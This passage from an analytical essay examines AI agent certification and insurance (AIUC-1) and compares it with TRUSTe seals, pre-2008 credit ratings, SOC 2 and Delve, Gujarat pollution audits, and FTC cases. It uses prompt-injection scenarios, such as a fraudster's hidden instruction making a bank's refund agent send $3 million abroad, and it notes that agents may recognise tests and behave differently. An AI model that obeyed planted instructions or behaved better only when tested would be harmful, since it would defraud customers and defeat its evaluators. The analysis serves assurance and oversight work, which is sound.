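2. AIUC compares the agent's safeguards, policies and technical documents with the standard.
3. AIUC helps the developer to fix whatever is missing.
4. AIUC attacks the agent to see whether it invents facts, leaks data, obeys hidden instructions or misuses its tools.
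5. An outside auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms to the standard.

The developer receives a certificate, a full audit report and a badge to show customers, according to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*. The certificate lasts a year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. Kvist confirmed in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a November 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that developers pay a yearly fee of five or six figures, depending mainly on the size of the product.

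At least two other audit firms have joined Schellman. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit of operational controls, and Sensiba has provisional accreditation. Certified products include ElevenLabs's voice agents, UiPath's automation software and Fin, a customer service agent from Intercom. In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, announced a joint offering with AIUC. According to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), it combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a widely used report on a company's security controls.

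### What the tests can show

AIUC's tests give better evidence than a configuration scan because somebody attacks the agent. But neither AIUC nor the certified companies appear to have published a full audit report or the share of applicants that fail. A pass rate would be of little use anyway, since AIUC helps applicants fix their gaps before the audit. Knowing how often each kind of attack succeeds against a certified agent would be far more useful to the bank.

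Kvist estimated roughly in the interview that up to 25% of certain attacks succeed in the first round, and that the rate often falls by 90% after repairs. That would leave 2.5%, which is a large improvement but may not be enough against a persistent attacker. If each attempt has an independent 2.5% chance of success, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.975⁵⁰).

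The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, who has invested in AIUC, cited research in which defences tuned against a fixed set of attacks failed once the attackers adapted. Kvist replied that AIUC runs several rounds and adds new attacks every quarter, and that deciding when to stop is a judgement about cost. That is sensible, but a developer who has just repaired an agent against known attacks will do well when AIUC repeats them. AIUC could address this by reporting results for attacks the developer had never seen, though it would still have to allow for models that recognise a test.

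The number of tests varies too. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports more than 5,000 simulated attacks, while UiPath's announcement, quoted in the wiki entry, reports more than 2,000. A simpler product may need fewer, but a buyer who sees only the badge can't tell how thorough the testing was.

The certificate also doesn't guarantee that an agent's failure rate is below a common limit. Kvist explained that much of the standard requires disclosure, because a hospital and a shop can accept different risks. Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documents alone can satisfy some requirements on safety and harm to society. The bank therefore has to read the report to find out how the agent performed and which safeguards were tested.

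### Which agent the certificate covers

AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the developer decides what counts as one and which agent to submit. Zeltser, a security executive, advises buyers to check which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. If a report refers only to "the agent", it probably doesn't cover what the customer will use.

The problem is most obvious with platforms. According to Insurtech Insights, customers run more than three million agents on ElevenLabs's software. Even 5,000 simulations can test only a tiny fraction of the instructions and tools those customers have added. The tests can show that the platform's own safeguards work, which benefits every customer. But an agent's safety also depends on its harness, as HarnessRisk showed, so the bank can't assume its refund agent is as safe as the one AIUC tested.

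In the interview, Kvist said AIUC was experimenting with certificates for a single customer's deployment, such as a bank's voice agent. AIUC would test the agent with that customer's policies. This is much closer to what the bank needs, although the developer would again be paying, in order to win the contract.

Neither the founders nor Sigman mentions a rule that the certificate lapses when the developer replaces the model. They rely on the quarterly tests to catch such changes. A new model could therefore run for up to about 13 weeks before AIUC tested it, or about six and a half weeks on average if it was installed at a random time. In six and a half weeks, an agent that handles 2,000 refund requests a week would handle about 13,000.

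According to the wiki entry, a certificate is current only if it reflects the latest quarterly update. Zeltser, however, writes that it reflects only the annual audit and that buyers should ask for the latest retest. The bank should follow Zeltser's advice and also require the supplier to report any change of model between tests.

A change of model could also affect the insurance. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, insurers' tools for controlling risk include making a safety standard a condition of cover and refusing some claims. If a policy requires the developer to report major changes, a developer that installs a new model without telling the insurer could lose its cover when a customer needs it.

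### What the insurance pays for

In February 2026 ElevenLabs became the first company to get an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. The policy covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). The announcement identifies the insurers only as "leading insurers".

Whether the policy covers a particular loss depends on its exact wording, which doesn't appear to be public. Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction in a document and the bank's agent obeys it by sending a refund. The agent hasn't invented a fact or leaked any data. Kvist listed "unauthorized actions" among the risks that the certification addresses, but the policy may not cover every risk that AIUC tests for.

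It is also unclear how much the policy would pay. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reported that AIUC advertised cover of up to $50 million when it launched, but the limit for ElevenLabs seems to be undisclosed. If all ElevenLabs customers shared a single limit of $50 million, that would be about $17 for each of the three million agents. A shared limit could run out if a flaw in the platform or in a widely used model affected thousands of customers at once. Sharing wouldn't matter if failures were rare and unconnected, since few customers would claim in any year. The bank should ask whether it would share the limit with others, and whether it could claim directly or would first have to win compensation from ElevenLabs.

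Dattani described one way to speed up payment, in which the insurer and the customer agree in advance that a defined event triggers a fixed sum, such as $1 million. This avoids a long court case over the size of the loss, but the sum may not match the damage. A bank that lost $3 million would still be $2 million short.

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and there are few useful ones for AI agents. AIUC offers them its test results instead, which Dattani said insurers can put into their pricing models to estimate how often an agent will fail and at what cost. The tests can estimate the share of attacks that succeed, but not how many times criminals will attack. If 2% of attacks succeed and each success costs $50,000, ten attacks a year would cost an average of $10,000, and a thousand would cost $1 million.

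In Pedowitz Group's *Can you actually put a price on the risk of a machine*, Dattani explains that insurers at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace for specialist insurance, pay the claims rather than AIUC. He told The Cognitive Revolution that AIUC would become a managing general agent, a company that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers. The insurers would pay AIUC based on their profit from the policies.

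No insurer appears to have announced a payment under an AIUC-backed policy, which isn't surprising because the first policy is less than a year old. Outsiders therefore can't yet check how readily the insurers pay, or whether certified agents cause fewer losses than others.

### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser reports that the security specialist Zack Korman has argued that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to the credit rating system before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid for their own ratings.

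AIUC also helps developers repair their agents before it tests them, which makes the conflict worse because a poor result would reflect badly on its own advice. At the launch, Kvist defended independent testing by saying, "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing". AIUC is less independent than that comparison suggests, because it resembles a crash-test laboratory that helped Toyota fix the car before testing it.

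AIUC also accredits the auditors. BSI and Sensiba both hold accreditation from national bodies to certify companies under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but for AIUC-1 they answer to AIUC. Schellman says that it works only as an independent assessor, not as an adviser, so it doesn't assess fixes that it recommended. But the developer still chooses its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. The auditor also relies on AIUC for the attack results. The partnership with the AICPA, the accountants' body, could help if the AICPA supervised how auditors apply AIUC-1 as well as SOC 2.

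The founders' main reply is that Moody's lost no money directly when its ratings proved wrong, whereas AIUC would. Dattani said AIUC earns much less or nothing from the insurance if the insurers have large losses. Kvist added that the insurers would stop working with AIUC and it would go out of business. The founders also point to a public log of changes to the standard, which about 250 security and risk leaders review. The log would show an attempt to weaken the wording, but not whether AIUC had started to test less thoroughly.

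### Testing the founders' reply

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the incentive is. AIUC's yearly income can be written as

$$R = F + cP + s\,\max(0,\; P - K - L)$$

Here $F$ is the income from certification fees, $P$ the premiums, $K$ the insurers' costs and $L$ the claims. AIUC receives a share $c$ of the premiums as a flat commission, which is common for managing general agents, and a share $s$ of any profit. The "max" keeps the profit share from falling below zero, so AIUC shares the insurers' profits but not their losses.

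Suppose 100 developers each pay $100,000 for certification, and 50 of them also pay $200,000 each for insurance. Fees total $10 million, and so do premiums. The insurers have costs of $3 million, including a 10% commission to AIUC, and give AIUC 20% of any profit. Under a strict standard, each insured developer has a 1% chance a year of a $10 million claim.

AIUC then considers a weaker standard that would double the chance of a claim to 2%. The easier certificate would attract 20 more developers, none of whom would buy insurance. The average results for a year would be:

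| | Strict standard | Weaker standard |
|---|---|---|
| Certification fees | $10.0m | $12.0m |
| Flat commission | $1.0m | $1.0m |
| AIUC's share of the insurers' profit | $0.8m | $0.5m |
| **AIUC's income** | **$11.8m** | **$13.5m** |
| Insurers' result after paying AIUC | $1.2m profit | $3.5m loss |

The weaker standard earns AIUC about $1.7 million more a year and costs the insurers about $4.7 million. A larger share of the profit wouldn't remove AIUC's incentive to weaken the standard. Even if AIUC received all the profit, the extra claims would reduce its income by only about $1.7 million, less than the $2 million it gained in fees. AIUC would need a 40% share of both profits and losses for the extra claims to offset the extra fees.

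The result depends heavily on how much AIUC earns from certification compared with insurance. Suppose instead that 500 developers each paid $20,000 for certification and $200,000 for insurance. If other conditions stayed in proportion and the weaker standard again brought in $2 million in fees, AIUC's share of the profit would fall by about $4 million, so it would earn more by staying strict. To judge the founders' argument, a buyer therefore needs to know how much of AIUC's income comes from each source, which AIUC doesn't seem to publish.

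Kvist's warning that AIUC would go out of business is the stronger part of the reply. In the first example, AIUC's income over five years under the strict standard would be about $59 million. If the insurers' departure cost AIUC that much, a rise of more than about three percentage points in the yearly chance of their leaving would outweigh the gain from the weaker standard. This is a serious deterrent if the insurers notice the change.

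Insurers might not notice a weaker standard for years. With 50 policies, they would expect an average of 1.5 claims in three years under the strict standard and three under the weaker one. But the strict standard would have a 19% chance of producing three or more claims, and the weaker one a 20% chance of producing one or none. Disputes over claims can delay the evidence further. Dattani recalled that when losses from computer failures and data leaks were new, insurers and their customers spent years in court over who had to pay.

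The insurers could also have less to lose than the example suggests, because insurers often pass part of their risk to reinsurers, which insure insurers. Dattani said the risk often ends up with them. If the insurers passed on 80% of the business, the weaker standard would cost them about $0.9 million a year instead of $4.7 million, and they would have less reason to check AIUC's work. The reinsurers would have more reason to check it, but they are less directly involved in the tests.

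But insurers could attack a random sample of certified agents themselves, without waiting for claims, and compare the results with AIUC's. They could also hold back AIUC's share of the profit for several years, until most claims had arrived. Either measure would make the founders' reply much more convincing, and AIUC could strengthen it further by publishing the terms.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a stronger arrangement, in which the companies that develop the most advanced models would be insured by a mutual insurer that they own. Each company's money would be at risk when another member caused a loss, so the members would have a direct reason to insist on strict standards for one another. But they would also share an interest in keeping those standards cheap to meet, so somebody outside the group would still need to check the standards.

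### Insurers that exclude AI and insurers that sell cover for it

AIUC is selling insurance while some large insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. American International Group, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for claims involving AI, as S&P Global noted in 2026, citing the Financial Times. W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, for several kinds of professional and management liability insurance, would remove cover for claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI.

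Many older policies don't mention AI, so neither the insurer nor the customer knows whether they cover it. An exclusion removes the uncertainty by denying the customer cover. A broad exclusion could affect even a claim in which AI played a small part, for example if a bank employee gave bad advice after reading a summary written by an AI agent. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four government measures to support a market for AI insurance.

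One in five policyholders has already filed an AI-related claim, according to *Insurance moves* (Bolivar, 2026), though not necessarily over an AI agent. That category can be very broad. For example, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a lawsuit over discrimination by AI in hiring. Such cases may help insurers price cover for lawsuits over hiring software, but they are little help in estimating how often a refund agent will pay the wrong person.

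Other companies see the exclusions as an opportunity. Armilla AI, which writes policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's, offers up to $25 million of cover and includes a certification of the AI system with each policy. It therefore combines rating and insurance, as AIUC does, which raises the same questions about how it earns its money. Testudo and Harbor have also entered the market. *The risk-averse skydiver building insurance for AI agents* (Sellers, 2026) profiles Harbor, a start-up with four Stanford-educated founders.

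Separate policies for AI can lead to disputes over which insurer should pay. Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* describes a package in which the insurer Chaucer covers up to $10 million in losses from data breaches and system failures, while Armilla covers AI liability under a separate policy with a limit of at least $25 million. If a fraudster tricked a bank's agent into revealing customer records, both policies might seem to apply. If the bank had bought two such policies from unconnected insurers, each could expect the other to pay.

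The limits are also small compared with the worst losses insurers fear. *No Section 230 for AI. Enter the Insurers* (Parekh, 2026) puts AI cover at between $9 million and $50 million a policy. Neely repeats the warning that a $20 coding agent could cause $200 million of damage. A $50 million policy would leave $150 million of such a loss unpaid. A small developer would probably go bankrupt before it could pay the rest, and its customers would bear the loss even though the agent was certified and insured.

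## Older markets in which the rated party pays

Unlike AIUC, most certifiers have no insurance income at stake and only collect a fee from the company they assess. This arrangement, known as "rated party pays", creates a conflict of interest, but it also avoids having to split the bill among customers, which can be hard. If a rating costs $30,000 and 300 customers want to read it, they could pay $100 each, but every customer would rather let the others pay and borrow a copy. The rated company gains from all 300 readers, so it is willing to pay the whole bill. Companies in other industries have bought assurance this way for decades, and researchers have tested how well it works.

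### TRUSTe's privacy seal

In 1997 TRUSTe began to offer websites a seal to show visitors that they followed good privacy practices. A site paid up to $7,999 a year for it. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than sites without it. A seal is good news about a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

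$$P(\text{seal} \mid \text{trustworthy}) > P(\text{seal} \mid \text{untrustworthy})$$

Edelman needed a measure of trustworthiness that didn't come from TRUSTe, and took it from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a different email address in every form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as the paper discloses. The comparison covered about half a million popular sites:

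| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| Privacy seal from BBBOnLine, a competitor | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

About 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal.

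Edelman's explanation, in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, is adverse selection. Sites with bad practices had a lot to gain from looking respectable, and they could get the seal because TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. TRUSTe also had little reason to turn them away because, as Edelman points out, a certifier that charges for each certificate earns nothing by rejecting an applicant.

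The result could also have arisen because sites that buy seals are more likely to have forms and downloads, which give a site more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. When Edelman compared only sites with these features, the estimated effect was about half as large but still statistically significant.

BBBOnLine checked applicants more thoroughly and required them to belong to a local branch of the Better Business Bureau, an American business association. Three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, which is a lower share than average, but the evidence is weak because a random group of that size would contain three or fewer about 7% of the time. BBBOnLine later closed its privacy seal to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. It had charged about as much as TRUSTe, so sites may have avoided it because of the stricter checks and the long wait. Akerlof's argument predicts this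 outcome for careful raters.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings of an early version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. It also objected, fairly, that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy, since a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still comply with its privacy policy. But users probably took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general, just as the buyer of a trust score may assume that it covers more than the rater tested.

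The reply also reveals problems with TRUSTe's own checks. Edelman had named four untrustworthy sites, and TRUSTe said that two were no longer in its programme and that it had listed a third by mistake. If the list contained more such mistakes, some of the 50 sites in the table may never have had the seal. However, a TRUSTe representative acknowledged in a comment below the post that some companies had left the programme because Edelman had pointed them out. Edelman, an outsider, had used automated test data to find members that TRUSTe, which charged a yearly fee, had not removed.

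TRUSTe's published rules required every member to be recertified each year. A later complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (2015), alleged that TRUSTe had carried out no annual review in more than 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013. The complaint also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients go on calling it a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008.

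TRUSTe agreed to settle in November 2014 and paid $200,000, the FTC announced. That is less than $200 for each skipped review. The following March, the FTC (2015) approved the final order, which prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process. In 2017 TRUSTe settled another case, in which New York's attorney general alleged that it had failed to scan "most or all" of 32 customers' children's websites for tracking software, the law firm Hunton (2017) reported.

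A certifier saves money by skipping a review, and the customer is unlikely to complain because it keeps the seal without being reviewed. Visitors to the site can't tell that the review was skipped. This is another reason to follow Zeltser's advice on AIUC-1 and ask for the latest retest.

### Credit ratings before 2008

A mortgage-backed security gives investors a share of the payments on thousands of home loans. Investors could hardly inspect the loans, so they relied on grades from Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), with AAA as the highest. Rating agencies originally sold ratings to investors by subscription. In 1970 they began to charge the issuer, the company or bank selling the security, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by a US Senate subcommittee. The economist Lawrence White has suggested that the photocopier was one reason, because it let investors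 share ratings without paying for them.

An issuer could shop for a good grade by showing a planned security to several agencies, finding out roughly how each would rate it, and hiring the most generous. It could also change the mix of loans or the way the security divided up losses until an agency's model gave it a AAA rating. At a Senate hearing in 2009, Senator Richard Shelby compared this to hiring an agency as a consultant on how to get a better rating. Demos' *Reforming the Rating Agencies* records the reply of Mary Schapiro, who was about to lead the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that payment by the issuer was "really at the heart of the conflict problem".

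Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in 2009 that shopping for ratings inflates them even if every rater is honest. Suppose an agent deserves a trust score of 70, and honest raters' scores vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 5. A developer who buys one score can expect 70. If the developer buys three and publishes only the best, the expected score is about 74. With a standard deviation of 10, it is about 78. The inflation is therefore worst for products that are hard to rate. A developer could get the same effect by repeating one rater's test. Buyers could prevent this only if they knew about every score the developer had bought.

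The mortgage grades were badly wrong. Moody's gave AAA to 9,029 mortgage securities in 2006, more than 30 every working day. It later downgraded 83% of the $869 billion in mortgage securities that it rated AAA that year. HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony* quotes these figures from a 2010 hearing of the official inquiry into the crisis. The Senate report found that on one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which repackage other debts.

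Downgrades on this scale don't prove that the agencies inflated grades to win business. House prices fell across the United States, and an honest rater could have failed to foresee that. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, gives several causes in *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010), beginning with a lack of oversight by the SEC. The Senate subcommittee adds that the law prevented the SEC from overseeing the substance of the agencies' models.

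There is also direct evidence of pressure. The Center for Public Integrity reported that internal documents described the raters as "beholden" to the investment banks. The Senate report concludes that analysts at both agencies knew mortgage risks were growing. It also concludes that accurate ratings would have slowed sales of the securities and so reduced the agencies' profits.

The best evidence comes from comparisons between raters who faced the same market. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises two of them. John Griffin and Dragon Tang compared two teams at a single agency and found that the team monitoring existing CDOs judged them more accurately than the team handling new business. The difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared the grades that two agencies,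 one paid by issuers and the other by investors, gave the same companies. The grades differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, but a shared mistake about house prices can't easily explain either result.

### When reputation keeps a rater honest

Rating agencies have long argued that their reputation keeps them honest, because issuers gain nothing from a grade that nobody believes. The record on ordinary corporate bonds gives this some support. Issuers pay for those ratings too, yet over many years bonds with lower grades have defaulted more often. Moody's was also far less generous with companies than with mortgage securities. At the time of the 2010 hearing, only four American corporations had its AAA grade.

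But a rater can have a reputation for accuracy among investors and one for leniency among issuers with weak products. If issuers choose the rater, a reputation for leniency can bring in business for as long as investors accept the grades. In the market for mortgage securities, a few large banks brought in much of the business, so an agency could lose a lot by offending one of them. Lenient grades were also harder to spot, because the products had a short history and rising house prices let struggling borrowers refinance or sell instead of defaulting.

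In a 2012 model of these incentives, Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro found that agencies are more likely to inflate grades in a boom, when more investors accept ratings without question and failures are less likely to expose the rater. Competition can make this worse in their model, since an issuer with more agencies to choose from is more likely to find a generous one.

Trust scores for agents resemble mortgage ratings more than corporate bond ratings in that the products are new and have almost no record of losses, many raters compete, and a developer can adjust an agent until it passes. The aftermath of the financial crisis also gives little reason to rely on reputation to discipline raters. Moody's and S&P suffered severe public embarrassment and are still the two largest credit rating agencies.

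### SOC 2 reports and the allegations against Delve

A bank buying software will usually ask the supplier for a SOC 2 report, which is an accounting firm's opinion on the supplier's controls under criteria set by the AICPA. The report always covers security, and the supplier can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often three to twelve months.

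For example, a supplier may have a rule to cancel departing employees' accounts within a day. For a Type 2 report, the auditor might pick 25 recent departures and check when the supplier closed each account. If the supplier missed the deadline for 5% of departures, a sample of 25 would contain no failures about 28% of the time (0.95²⁵), so even an honest auditor can miss a problem. The report also covers only the controls in its scope, so a supplier could get a favorable report on its account management while its agent refunds the wrong customers.

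The supplier chooses and pays the auditor because it wants to show one report to many customers. Many suppliers also buy software that collects the evidence and prepares the documents, often from a company that also introduces them to auditors. That company can send an auditor dozens of clients, or stop sending them. An auditor who depends on those referrals may be as reluctant to offend the software company as a rating agency was to offend a large bank.

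Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million, sells this kind of software. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the company faked compliance by producing false evidence and writing auditors' conclusions, which audit firms then approved without proper checks. The security research firm IANS, in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), and the business magazine Inc. reported the allegations.

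Delve disputes the allegations. It attributes the similarities between its customers' reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to an article carried by Infinity Compliance. Oliver had not verified them when writing *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* but considered them specific enough to take seriously.

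Reports could well look alike because auditors use standard wording and many start-ups run on the same cloud services. The test results would be better evidence than the wording. Suppose honest auditors find at least one failed control at 30% of companies. The chance that 20 unrelated reports from an honest auditor all contain no failures is then about 0.08% (0.7²⁰). A large buyer that receives reports from many suppliers could run this check on any auditor, and a similar one on certificates for agents.

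*SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) argues that the Delve affair reveals a gap between what a report says and what happens inside a supplier. That would be true even if Delve did nothing wrong, because a buyer who sees only the finished report can't tell who gathered the evidence or whether the auditor tested it. A bank can ask its supplier both questions. If the report turns out to be worthless, the bank may have let a poorly secured supplier access its customers' data, and IANS warns that liability may fall on the companies that relied on the report.

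### A trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly emissions audit. The factories hired and paid the auditors. As safeguards, the regulator certified auditors, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

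These safeguards didn't work well. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees for the textile plants that made up most of the sample. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The bank can make a similar comparison for an agent's certificate. If the certificate costs less than the tests it describes, someone may be skipping some of them, although automation can make tests cheap.

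The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. About half stayed in the usual system. For the others, chosen at random, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool.
3. They sent engineering colleges to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
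4. In the second year, they paid auditors between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at factories in the usual system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty in both groups:

| Measure | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
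| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that were just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeated readings for airborne particles that were just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" means 75% to 100% of the legal limit. The reform cut false reports by about 80%, although auditors still placed too many readings (39%) in that range.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported more honestly in the reformed one. This is strong evidence that the problem was the incentives rather than a few dishonest firms. It also suggests that certifying auditors isn't enough if factories still choose and pay them.

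Pollution fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in the reformed group. Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because of how the regulator applied penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit. Honest reports changed behaviour where they were likely to lead to expensive penalties. Similarly, a more accurate trust score will improve agents only if buyers refuse to deploy the bad ones or pay less for them.

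The reformed group's auditors reported higher pollution than those in the usual system, so its factories looked worse on paper even though they were cleaner by the end. A buyer could similarly mistake the better of two agents for the worse one by comparing its score from a strict rater with the other agent's score from a lenient rater.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses mattered, but that comparison wasn't randomised. They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300. They warn that the effect could fade over time, for example if the engineering colleges began to collude with the auditors.

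### Applying the Gujarat reforms to agents

Random assignment and a central pool would work for agents in much the same way. A developer who can't choose the auditor can't shop for a lenient one, and an auditor with a fixed fee doesn't lose income by reporting a failure. An auditor may need weeks to learn how a complicated agent works, so assignments might have to last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of this length for financial audits, where an auditor also has to learn a lot about each client.

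Repeat measurements are harder to adapt to agents. An inspector can return to a chimney with the same instrument and measure the same pollutant. An agent may have a new model or new tools by the time it is retested, and it may answer differently even if nothing has changed. If the auditor has published the test questions, the developer may have prepared the agent for them. The agent might also recognise the test and behave differently for it, much as Gujarat's factories knew the date of the auditor's visit and could run their filters that day.

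In one respect, agents are easier to check than factories, whose past emissions nobody can preserve for a second test. A developer can often keep an exact copy of the harness, and of the model too if it controls the model, so a second tester could run new questions of the same type on the same version. If another company hosts the model, the developer would need that company to keep the old version available.

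The second tester would still have to allow for chance. Suppose an auditor reports that two out of 100 attacks succeeded, and the second tester finds six out of 100. If the true rate is 4%, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five, so the result is weak evidence against the auditor. But if the same auditor's reports on 20 agents add up to 40 successful attacks in 2,000, and the second tester finds 120, chance is not a plausible explanation. Repeat tests can therefore identify a lenient auditor more reliably than they can a single false report. The bonus in Gujarat also used each auditor's average accuracy.

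Researchers could look for suspicious clusters of scores without running any tests. For example, if developers block agents that score below 700 on Mnemom's scale, researchers could check whether unusually many agents score just above 700. A cluster might be innocent, since a developer may repair an agent until it passes and then stop. Repeated readings ruled out the innocent explanation in Gujarat, and agents would need repeat tests to rule it out here.

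The scheme's legal authority may be the hardest part to copy. Gujarat's factories had to submit an audit or risk losing their water and electricity, but about 30% of those in the trial still didn't submit one in a given year. Certification is usually voluntary for AI agents, so if one certifier assigned auditors at random, the developers with the most to hide could go to another that let them choose their own, unless large customers such as banks refused to accept the second certifier's certificates.

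## Who is liable when a score is wrong

Suppose a developer pays a rater $50,000 to assess its customer service agent, and the agent gets an "A". A bank reads the report and, relying on the rating, gives the agent control of refunds. A fraudster then hides an instruction in an uploaded document, and the agent sends $3 million of customers' money abroad. Payment law in the United States and the EU generally requires a bank to restore money that leaves customers' accounts without their authority, so the bank bears the loss first. It can sue the developer, but a small developer may not have $3 million, so the bank will then try to recover the money from the rater.

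To win, the bank has to show that the rater broke a promise, made a claim it couldn't support or worked carelessly. Showing that the agent failed isn't enough, because some A-rated agents will fail even if the rater is careful. If each has a 1% chance of a serious incident in a year, a rater with 100 of them should expect about one.

### Advertising claims and the Workado case

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising even if the seller believed its own claims. Since 1972 it has held that a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. "Detects 98% of attacks" is an objective claim, while "The name you can trust" is probably just sales talk. An "A" for security may imply that somebody tested the agent's security, which is also an objective claim.

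The closest precedent concerns Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text at $49 a month and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, and Workado hadn't tested it. Workado took the 98.3% from the students' test on academic writing, although its customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday text. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written material.

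In announcing the case, the FTC said the tool was 53% accurate on general text, and an official compared it to a coin toss. The comparison is misleading because the tool seems to have rarely labeled human text as AI. If the students' figures of 74.5% overall and 53.2% on AI text come from a test with equal amounts of human and AI text, the model was right about 96% of the human text (2 × 74.5 − 53.2), though it missed almost half of the AI text.

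A rater repeats Workado's mistake if it tests a model as a chatbot and advertises the result for agents with access to payments. The Pitstop's offer to reveal an agent's hidden values looks even harder to defend, because Workado at least tested its model to get its number, while none of The Pitstop's published checks includes a question about an agent's values.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the final order in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, it may advertise how well its detectors work only if it has "competent and reliable evidence". Qualified people must have gathered that evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts. Workado must also keep its test data, its reasons for thinking the data suit the expected use, and any evidence that contradicts its claims. Two advocacy groups wanted the FTC to require independent testing as well, but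 the FTC declined.

A seller of trust scores may struggle to meet this standard because no profession has settled how to test whether an agent is trustworthy. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards of evidence for AI performance claims were still developing. A rater would be safer advertising a specific test result, such as "resisted 490 of 500 attacks in this configuration", than claiming that the agent is trustworthy.

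The rule also applies to raters that sell only to businesses. In *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, Fleischaker (2026) explains that the FTC holds claims aimed at companies to the same standards. In several recent cases, it also charged vendors for supplying others with deceptive marketing material. A rater that gives a developer a misleading badge to show to banks could face a similar charge.

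But the FTC is unlikely to recover the bank's $3 million. The Workado order required no payment, although each later violation can cost up to $53,088. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised settlement orders under which Cox Media Group and two other firms will pay $930,000 over false claims about an AI marketing service. Without a settlement, the agency would have had to win an administrative order and then sue for money in federal court, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

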